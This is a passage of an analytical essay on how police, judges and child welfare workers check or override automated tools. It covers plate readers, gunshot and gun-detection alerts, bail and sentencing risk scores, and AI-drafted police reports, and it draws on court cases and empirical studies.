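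O'Connor's warning is mostly about the system's history of errors, which an officer in a patrol car is unlikely to know. Even the people who keep the records may not know it. The chief clerk in Phoenix testified that this kind of mistake happened once every three or four years, but as Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent, she also said that her office found three more when it searched its files after Evans's arrest.

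A trial court later applied O'Connor's test to an Alabama arrest on a warrant that was no longer valid. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the court accepted the arrest because staff had found the mistake within 10 to 15 minutes and it saw no credible evidence of routine problems. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in *Herring v. United States* (2009), but indicated that it would treat reckless record-keeping by police differently.

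### Denise Green's licence plate

Late on March 30, 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car with a licence plate reader. The reader misread a 3 on her plate as a 7 and reported a stolen vehicle. The officers could not make out the plate in the blurry photograph. They had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number and a description of the Lexus to other officers. The dispatcher replied that the number was wanted but belonged to a grey GMC truck.

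Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this and saw Green drive by. He noticed that the first three characters of her plate matched, and he followed her, at one point stopping behind her at a red light. He never read the whole plate, although nothing blocked his view. Once other officers arrived, they ordered Green out of the car at gunpoint, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. He checked the full number only after searching her and the car. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* reports that one officer asked, "It's not a seven?"

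Kim's partial check was weak because a plate with one misread character still matches the alert in the other six positions. If a misreading is equally likely at any of the seven positions, comparing the first three characters will catch it only three times in seven.

The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch with the truck suggested a further crime, since thieves sometimes put stolen plates on another car. But a misread plate would produce the same mismatch. Reading the plate would have shown which explanation was right, and Kim admitted that if he had read it, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

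In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the case to a jury without deciding whether Kim, the officer who made the stop, was liable. Police need reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, to stop someone briefly, and the city did not dispute that an unconfirmed plate-reader alert falls short of it. The trial judge had thought it reasonable for Kim to assume that the officers in the camera car had checked the plate. The appeals judges found that plausible but thought a jury could disagree, because nobody had told Kim the plate had been checked and he knew the vehicle did not match.

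The ruling suggests judging an officer's response to any alert by whether the officer had time to verify it and how hard that would have been. Kim could have checked in a few seconds while he waited for other officers before making an armed stop. Officers should also check more carefully when acting on a mistake would do more harm, so one who plans to point a gun at a driver should do more to verify an alert than one who plans to ask her a question.

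San Francisco shares the responsibility. It trained officers to compare the plate with the alert and confirm that the number was wanted, but no policy assigned these checks to either the camera car's officers or the officer making the stop. A rule that officers must call an alert "unverified" on the radio until someone has read the plate would have prevented Kim from assuming that someone already had.

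### What a gunshot alert can justify

An officer can check a plate reader's alert by reading the licence plate, but cannot listen again to a noise in the street. ShotSpotter, a widely used gunshot detection system, places acoustic sensors around a neighbourhood. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and estimates their source from the times and angles at which they reached different sensors. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. This review should take less than 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

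By the time officers receive a gunshot alert, someone they cannot question has already made the only check on the sound. Officers can still look for bullet casings, witnesses or an injured person. Even a correct alert shows only where and when someone fired a gun, not who fired it.

Courts have mostly treated an alert as one fact among several. In *United States v. Rickmon*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the stop of a car coming from the source of a ShotSpotter gunshot alert in Peoria, Illinois. A summary by Lexipol, which supplies policies to police departments, says the judges compared the alert to an anonymous informant. They did not decide whether ShotSpotter was reliable, although the defendant had complained that the police kept no records of false alarms. According to Quarles & Brady, the law firm that represented the defendant, an alert alone would not have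 justified the stop, and one judge thought the other facts were too weak as well.

O'Connor's comparison with informants was more demanding, because she wanted courts to examine a source's reliability. This is very hard when a department keeps no record of false alarms.

Wisconsin's judges disagreed about how much a ShotSpotter alert should count. Milwaukee officers who reached the scene within a minute of an alert found Avan Nimmer walking alone. They said he sped up, reached into his left pocket and turned that side away from them, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State Supreme Court Rules in Milwaukee ShotSpotter Case*. The trial court reasoned that police should have investigated "anyone they encountered" within a couple of blocks in the first minute or two, according to iNFOnews' *Court backs arrest by officers responding to ShotSpotter*. The state supreme court upheld the stop in 2022.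 Three justices thought less suspicion is enough when the suspected crime is serious, while three others gave the alert no special weight, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022).

The trial court's reasoning would let police stop many innocent people. If 40 percent of alerts are real gunfire, the shooter always stays nearby, and officers find five people within two blocks, each of the five has on average an 8 percent chance of being the shooter. Most of the suspicion had to come from Nimmer's behaviour.

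Forty percent is a generous assumption. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts over 17 months and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 percent of them. In New York, police confirmed a shooting after 13 percent of the 940 alerts in June 2023 and classified only 5 percent as unfounded. The other 82 percent were unconfirmed, which could mean fireworks or a shot that left no trace, so the true share of alerts caused by gunfire is uncertain.

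New York's contract set a target of 90 percent, calculated by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings, so it did not measure false alarms. If the company sends 100 alerts in a month and misses 20 shootings, it scores 83 percent. If it also sends 80 alerts for fireworks, its score rises to 90 percent. The New York City Comptroller later said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company a reason to over-report.

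The New York police object to judging the system by confirmed shootings and say its value lies in reaching victims sooner. The audit found that officers arrived about a minute and a half faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Faster arrival is a good reason to send a car, since a wasted trip takes an officer perhaps half an hour, but it is a much weaker reason to search whoever is there.

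Some Chicago officers also relied on how often alerts occurred in an area, a practice that checking any single alert could not correct. The inspector general read 72 reports of stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a case number with an alert. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area. One officer stopped and patted down a man partly because there had been many alerts nearby. The man had also made an obscene gesture at the police and had something heavy in his pocket. The officer found no weapon. If officers count alerts without asking how many were confirmed, they can mistake frequent fireworks on a street for frequent shootings.

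### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, a camera system called Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student waiting for a lift after football practice, was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

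- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **By 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers, many with their guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends, according to a lawsuit the four filed in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*).

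Three people looked at the image and reached the right answer within two minutes. The system texted the principal a cancellation, but she acted without knowing about it. According to The Banner, a state inspector general found that someone who opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook that message. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

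A principal who believes that a student has a gun should not wait long to call the police, but this alert was already 13 minutes old, and neither she nor the school's officer had found out what the reviewers decided. The responding officers were then told of a person with a weapon, with no indication that the report had started with software. The lawsuit also alleges that they had the photograph and did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

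The police could have learned of the cancellation by asking the district's safety office. Ten people in the police department had received the original notification. A simple rule would require dispatchers to ask whether a report of a gun comes from a witness or a camera alert and, if an alert, whether anyone has cancelled it. Officers could still set off while the dispatcher asked.

The district has retrained staff and still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Fewer than 1 percent of its alerts have required a call to the police, so reviewers prevent many needless responses, but they must stay attentive through more than 99 other alerts for each one that requires a call.

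### Predicted places and people

Forecasting software is harder for an officer to question than an alert, because the officer often has nothing to check. Predictive patrol programs use past crime reports to choose where police should spend time. If an officer visits one of those places and sees no crime, the forecast may still have been sound, just as a dry afternoon doesn't prove that a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain was wrong.

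An officer can question what the forecast implies about the people in that place. Mann notes in *Automation* that police may be more attentive in areas that software rates as high risk. A man who looks into parked cars may be searching for his own, but an officer who expects car thefts on that street is more likely to stop him. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in an area of expected crime is not enough by itself for reasonable suspicion, though officers may take the location into account. An officer should be able to explain a stop without mentioning the forecast, because otherwise he is treating a prediction about a street as evidence about a person.

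Other tools scored people, such as the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham's police force in England used to estimate whether someone under arrest would offend again within two years. The forecast helped custody officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. These officers had more room to disagree than Kim did, because the person was in front of them and they could read the file. However, an officer who gave a "high risk" person a place on the programme could expect criticism if that person then hurt someone, while few people would notice if an officer wrongly refused a place. That gives officers a reason to follow high scores even when they doubt them.

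Durham has since stopped using HART. Chicago abandoned its list of people thought likely to be involved in shootings, and Los Angeles dropped the patrol program PredPol in 2020. Police still use plate readers and gunshot sensors widely, although Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in 2024. Camera systems that look for guns are spreading. In February 2026 the founder of VOLT AI said that hundreds of schools used its technology, according to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*. He did not expect a mistake like the one at Kenwood because a person reviews each alert first, though people had also reviewed the Kenwood alert.

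### Officers who ignore or spoil the data

Officers do not always defer to these tools. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, summarises the sociologist Sarah Brayne's study of Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol and Angèle Christin's study of prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial risk score. Both groups felt that the technology could monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet or by manipulating the data until the system was useless.

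Some of this resistance may protect the public, since a patrol officer who ignores a bad forecast will not stop people because of it. The officers' worry is also reasonable, because supervisors can use records of where officers go to monitor them as well as to prevent crime.

But due process calls for officials to question whether an output is right about the person in front of them. An officer who ignores every forecast because he dislikes being tracked will ignore the good ones too, and he gives no reasons that a supervisor or defence lawyer could examine. If officers record patrols they did not make, analysts may conclude that patrols don't prevent crime in those places, and the department may send officers to the wrong streets, which may harm people those officers never meet.

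Sergeant Kim could have usefully questioned the alert by reading Green's plate and radioing that it did not match. His reason would have concerned her car specifically, other officers could have checked it, and the department could have recorded the mismatch as a plate reader error. A department that wants officers to raise such doubts should make it easy to report a wrong alert or a poor forecast, and should not use those reports to rate the officers who file them.

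## How judges use risk scores

Judges have more freedom than patrol officers to depart from automated recommendations. A judge who sees a risk score at a bail hearing or sentencing can usually also consult the defendant's record and some account of the offence, and make the final decision herself. This freedom helps defendants and the public only if judges correct more mistakes than they cause when they depart from the score. Researchers know a good deal about how often judges depart from scores, less about why, and least about whether doing so helps.

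In a 2026 review of mainly American research from 2010 to 2025, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores and show little sign of using them as a shortcut. That should ease the fear that judges let scores decide for them. But it doesn't show that judges reject the right scores, because a judge who departs from a third of the recommendations may still accept most of the mistaken ones.

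### How often judges depart

In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled this recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Virginia began attaching risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score leads to a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

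How often judges override a risk tool depends on what the tool recommends as well as on how independent the judges are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases. They rejected 54 percent of its recommendations to detain but only 12 percent of its recommendations to release, which covered about 84 percent of defendants. The same judges would probably have overridden a harsher tool far more often.

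### The Dane County trial

An override rate also can't show what a judge would have done without the score. To find out, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that a court employee numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge got a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation.

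In every case the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment in advance.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 69.9 percent without it. On balance, the printout moved the decision towards the recommendation in about one case in 18. Most of the agreement came from the judge and the tool reaching the same view separately, which is not surprising, since both relied on the defendant's record. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate for judges who saw the score, but in the trial's figures that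 is the rate without it.)

The judge required cash bail from about 25 percent of defendants both with and without the printout, but the printout changed which defendants had to pay. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without the printout and 52 percent with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 15 percent of cases without the printout and 11 percent with it.

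These changes do not seem to have made the decisions more accurate. Nobody can see how a person who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. But splitting cases by even and odd numbers puts similar people in each group, so each group should contain about the same number who would have stayed out of trouble. If more of those people get signature bonds in one group, fewer people in that group had to post cash unnecessarily.

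In the early data that Imai and colleagues published, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group. Without the printout, 494 of them had no recorded new crime and 211 did. With it, the figures were 503 and 202. In a group of 948, the printout may therefore have spared about nine people unnecessary cash bail and prevented about nine mistaken releases. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and mistaken releases involving violent crime rose from 36 to 44. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

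The tool alone would have produced more false alarms than the judge, partly because it recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants. This is evidence against replacing this judge with this tool, but weaker evidence against the simulated gains from New York, which came from a different model and different judges.

With about 945 people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, which would affect 200 to 300 people a year in a court system with 10,000 bail hearings. The same judge decided the cases with and without printouts. The judge may have learned from the printouts which facts the tool counted and begun to weigh them similarly in the other cases, which would make the printout's effect look smaller than it was.

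### Why judges depart

A judge may depart from a score because she thinks the prediction is wrong, or because she accepts the prediction but thinks something else matters more. The Virginia evidence mostly supports the second reason. The state's tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy.

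Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have seen their chance of going to jail or prison rise by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 53 percent. The actual increases were 4 points and 12 percent. Judges who were lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old were probably applying a view about blame that the tool's designers had left out, rather than misjudging the risk.

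The same freedom allowed judges to treat defendants unequally. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, the gap between the sentences of Black and white defendants widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. But judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the gap widened statewide, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

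An override rate wouldn't show whether either of these departures was a problem or a success. People who think judges should consider each person individually will welcome the leniency towards young defendants, but they can't treat every departure as evidence of careful judgment, because the same discretion led to the departures that harmed Black defendants.

Judges may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of Virginia's scores declined over time, possibly because the scores predicted poorly. When they tried to build a better tool, its predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, even under ideal conditions. Such a tool can sort large groups into higher and lower risk, but it adds little to what a judge could guess about one defendant from the file. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that pretrial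 detention in a large Texas county fell by 8.5 percent after the courts adopted risk scores, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

### Why judges follow

Judges can have reasons unrelated to accuracy for following a recommendation. Like Durham's custody officers, many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed expected more blame for a release that went badly than for jailing someone who would have behaved. A low score can offset this imbalance, because the judge can say the state's own tool rated the person low risk.

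Virginia's legislature wanted longer sentences for dangerous sex offenders, so the risk tool for those cases could raise the recommended maximum but never lower it. Yet sentences fell on average after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac offer a possible explanation, which is that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency.

Kentucky provides a better test because its judges had risk scores before they received advice on how to use them. Before June 2011, judges could see whether the tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. That month, state policy began recommending against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

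Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, for whom there was a new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, for whom there was none. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 percent for the first two groups. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

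Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as an earlier conviction or missed court date. Judges could see without software that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a release went badly. Some judges may instead have read it as a statement of what the state wanted, which would produce the same result.

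On either explanation, Kentucky's judges changed their decisions because of the advice, although they still rejected it most of the time. Judges can therefore override advice often and still be strongly influenced by it. The advice in Kentucky only ever favoured leniency. If a recommendation to detain works the same way, a judge who doubts it can legally release the defendant but will take all the blame if she is wrong.

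### The tool that judges could not find

Judges in Pennsylvania appear to use risk scores even less than judges in Virginia. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania's courts have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance that a person will be convicted again within three years. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties about it. Only two regularly looked at the result, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

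Many of the judges did not know enough about the tool to reject it. Several asked Pruss to show them where the result appeared on the sentencing form. One did not believe that their county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The state had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss.

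Judges who understood the tool had a good reason to ignore it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. For people with a low or high score, the form displays only "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge order a background report before sentencing. Most judges already had firm habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half did not find them useful. A report can take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant whom the tool had identified for a lighter sentence might wait in jail for it, and one judge refused to keep people there for eight more weeks just because "some computer program said so".

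About half the judges also objected that a formula leaves out a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias. But Pruss found that these concerns usually came up later in the interviews than complaints that the tool was useless or hard to find. Some critics of the tool were enthusiastic about a more detailed risk assessment that their own county used, so general distrust of algorithms explains only a small part of the judges' response to the tool.

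The sample was small, and only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most of their colleagues, so actual use may be even lower. The commission's data also showed that the tool had not changed how often judges ordered reports.

Pennsylvania's judges had plenty of agency and authority to question risk scores, but they lacked some of the means. A judge who doesn't know what "Additional Information" refers to can't question the prediction behind it, and she may do harm without meaning to. One judge suggested that the words could prompt a judge to wonder how dangerous the defendant is. If so, a person with a low score could come under suspicion because of a label intended to help him.

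### When an override helps

Whether departing from a risk score improves decisions depends partly on how many wrong recommendations judges override and how many correct ones. Suppose a tool makes a recommendation in 1,000 bail cases and is wrong in 300 of them, and judges override it 300 times. Each override corrects a mistake if the recommendation was wrong and creates one if it was right.

If judges chose their overrides at random, only 30 percent would correct a mistake, because the tool is wrong 30 percent of the time. In 300 overrides, they would correct 90 mistakes and create 210, raising the total number of mistakes from 300 to 420.

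| Overrides that hit a mistake (of 300) | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 (chosen at random) | 90 | 210 | 420 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

The judges' overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are right. That is a demanding standard, because overrides made at random would be right only 30 percent of the time. A judge who is right in 40 percent of her overrides is better than chance at finding the tool's errors, but she still makes the results worse.

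A more accurate tool leaves judges fewer mistakes to correct, so those who keep the habits they formed with a poor tool may do harm when the court buys a better one.

The break-even point is half only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose jailing someone who would have behaved is twice as bad as releasing someone who misses court. A judge who releases someone the tool recommended detaining then needs to be right only a third of the time to break even, because each success is worth two failures. A judge who detains someone the tool recommended releasing has to be right two-thirds of the time. On this view, courts should give judges more room to be lenient than to be harsh. In the mid-Atlantic city, slightly more than half of the overrides were harsh.

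### Judges who beat the tool

Angelova and colleagues used that city's cases to estimate how many judges do better than the tool when they override it. As in the New York simulations, they compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who simply preferred to release more people would not look like a poor predictor. They also used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

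On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the tool. For every 1,000 defendants, of whom the city's judges released about 830, that is roughly 20 more people. About 90 percent of the 62 judges did worse than the tool, and about six did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

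The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar experience and politics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. The judges' written reports included a description of the charges, the defendant's address and, in about a tenth of cases, a warning from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant posed a threat to a victim.

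The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of trouble, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict it better. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in how released defendants behaved. The better judges were less prone to this, and they relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as treatment for addiction.

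In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. This suggests that courts could improve overrides by training judges on which facts outside the score deserve attention, though nobody has tested such training on these judges. Courts also could not reserve the power to override for their best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify the best ones.

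Most of the misconduct in the data was new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, so patrol patterns do not seem to explain the judges' poor performance.

A bigger limitation is that the judges generally decided before the hearing, based on the written report, and then announced the result to a defendant who appeared by video link. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender provided little information. These judges had the power to decide, but they did not hear anyone in the sense that the stockyards ruling required.

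The 90 percent figure therefore measures how well judges second-guess a tool after reading a few pages. It is strong evidence against that practice but much weaker evidence about a judge who hears a defendant explain that he missed court because he was in hospital, since the city's procedure left almost no room for such an explanation to change the result.

### What it takes to catch a wrong score

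Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, whose tool displayed some wrong scores, had better information than these judges and did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw, which ran from 1 to 20, with the ones they should have seen.

Workers investigated only 66 percent of the cases that the tool labelled as ones they had to investigate, and 57 percent of those it labelled that way by mistake. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range, so the workers seem to have been right to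 doubt those scores.

The correction was incomplete, since the workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. But some of the families in those cases probably did need a visit. A wrong label meant only that the tool had miscalculated the score, not that the family was safe, and many of these families would have scored just below the threshold.

The workers had the caller's account and the county's records, and they knew how to use them because they had done the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have helped. A worker hired later might lack it, and the study cannot show how well someone who had only ever worked with the score would have done.

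The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had discretion and could see the facts that went into the score, but they had little information beyond the report and very little time. The comparison is imperfect, because a database error is easier to notice than a bad prediction, and someone who knows a family's history can see that a score of 3 makes no sense. Still, it suggests that courts should spend less effort reminding judges that they may disagree with a score and more effort giving them information they can use to evaluate it, such as the raw record, a pretrial officer's notes and a few minutes with the defendant.

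### What a null result can miss

Risk scores can shift punishment from one group to another without changing the average. In Virginia, the scores had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. But people who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion received sentences about 23 percent shorter than almost identical people who scored just above the cutoff. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, although the numbers were small.

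Researchers can also miss an effect because of the outcomes they measure. The Dane County analysis recorded whether the judge required cash bail, and Imai and colleagues divided bail into amounts below and above $1,000. If a printout led the judge to raise bail from $2,000 to $5,000, neither measure would change, but the increase could keep a poor defendant in jail. The risk of missing an effect is greater at sentencing, where a high score could lead a judge to add months without changing the decision to imprison. Psychologists call this anchoring, and judges were susceptible to it in the experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review.

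Disagreeing with a score is also harder in some courts than in others. The Dane County judge could ignore the printout without explaining why. A judge who has to write down a reason, or whose supervisor counts departures from the score, may follow a doubtful score because it is less trouble. This is plausible because in Kentucky even a recommendation with no penalty attached changed decisions. A trial without pressure to follow the score can't rule out automation bias in a court that has it. None of these studies tested whether warnings like those Wisconsin has required since *Loomis* change how judges read a score.

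Finally, the tools in these studies are old. Most risk scores in use add up points for a handful of facts, such as age and earlier convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one criminal justice agency that used a more advanced machine learning system, Pennsylvania's parole board. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model on the Dane County cases, and it did worse than the judge, but models available in 2024 are a poor guide to those of late 2026. A judge who disregards a score from one to six may respond differently to software that processes the whole file and generates a fluent written argument for its conclusion.

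## Reports, statements and rulings written by AI

A judge who doubts a risk score can check it against the police report, the defendant's record and what the lawyers tell her. If software also wrote the police report, she has much less to check the score against. Generative AI now drafts officers' accounts of arrests and parts of judges' rulings, and in one Arizona case it produced a statement in the voice of a dead man. An official who wants to question such a text may find that the person it is attributed to never wrote their own version.

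### From body camera to police report

Report-writing software usually transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and passes the transcript to a large language model, which writes a formal narrative for the officer to edit and sign. The report can become the basis of a criminal prosecution, as the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson explains in FlaglerLive's *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns*. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

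SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a draft report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during the call. No supervisor would approve that draft. The article presents subtler errors as more worrying, such as a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when the officer saw him reach "toward" it. "Into" suggests a gun and could justify force, while "toward" describes an ambiguous movement.

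Officers who write their own reports make mistakes like this too. But an unsure officer often writes "it appeared that" or leaves a gap, and a defence lawyer can ask about either. A language model tends to write guesses as fluently as facts taken from clear audio, so the report may contain no sign of doubt.

The recording also misses a lot. A police chief in Wyoming whose department is testing the software pointed out that a camera cannot smell alcohol on a driver's breath. The recording doesn't capture what an officer noticed or feared, which matters when a court decides whether force was reasonable.

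The order in which an officer works matters as much as the quality of the software's draft. If he writes down what he remembers and then watches the video, the court has two sources, and a conflict between them may reveal a mistake or a lie. If he reads the draft first, his report comes largely from the video, so its agreement with the video proves little. He may also absorb the draft's version of events and later testify to it sincerely. Asking officers to dictate a short account before they see the draft would take a few minutes and preserve most of the value of a separate account, much as asking magistrates for a provisional decision first would preserve their own view of a bail case.

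In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis, who was hearing a lawsuit over federal agents' use of force in Chicago, noted in a footnote that body camera footage showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force narrative. The agent gave it a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis thought this damaged the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the videos. A brief sentence leaves out most of an agent's reasons for using force, so a longer narrative has to include reasons the agent did not give.

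The footnote set no rule for police reports. The Seventh Circuit later vacated the injunction that Ellis had granted, because the underlying dispute had become moot, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*

### The Quidera hearing

Just after midnight on October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The trooper reported that Quidera had been driving over 100 mph, that his breath smelled of alcohol, that he showed six of six signs of impairment on an eye-movement test, and that there were open containers in the car. The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo AI had helped generate it and that the facts rested solely on the officer's account, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*.

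Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner (a judicial officer) of the Maricopa County Superior Court, presided over the hearing. He noted that the file did not include the trooper's original account and wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the trooper or the software had authored the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause "at this time" and released Quidera.

Raul Garcia, a representative of the Arizona Department of Public Safety, replied that the trooper remains the report's author and is responsible for its accuracy. Under department policy, troopers must complete training, check each draft against body camera footage and other evidence, and correct any errors, and a supervisor must then review the report (Pereira and Watts, *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*).

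This is a sensible procedure, but Fenzel could not know whether the trooper had followed it that night. Footage could confirm the open containers and perhaps the driving, but not the smell of alcohol. The court's only evidence of the smell was a sentence that the software might have written.

Fenzel's decision is still open to criticism. Judges have long accepted officers' statements that a colleague or prosecutor helped to write, because the officer who signs them vouches for the facts. A trooper who read the draft would surely have noticed if the software had falsely described the driver as drunk. Fenzel had better reason to doubt details, such as the score on the eye test, than to doubt that the trooper had seen signs of drinking. A short sworn supplement or the trooper's original dictation would have settled the matter.

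The decision also gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI. Quidera went free because the trooper admitted using it, and the judge would probably have found probable cause if the trooper had used the same software without mentioning it. If judges treat disclosure as a defect in the report, officers who have a choice will stop disclosing.

Fenzel left the prosecution free to continue, and Quidera soon faced charges. He missed his arraignment on November 12, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

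Fenzel took a more moderate approach in a domestic disturbance case that police in Gilbert, Arizona, had written up with Draft One. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours but said that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he knew so little about what the software had contributed. He rejected a felony charge for a separate reason, that the narrative did not show a threat of imminent injury. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised these concerns, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

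Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police departments a model disclosure. In it, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. An officer who dictated a full account and asked the software to tidy it could sign this honestly, but one who used Draft One probably could not, because that software writes the first narrative from the audio. Departments need different wording for the two uses, since Fenzel wanted to know whether the software had tidied an officer's account or written the first version.

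### Laws on disclosure and drafts

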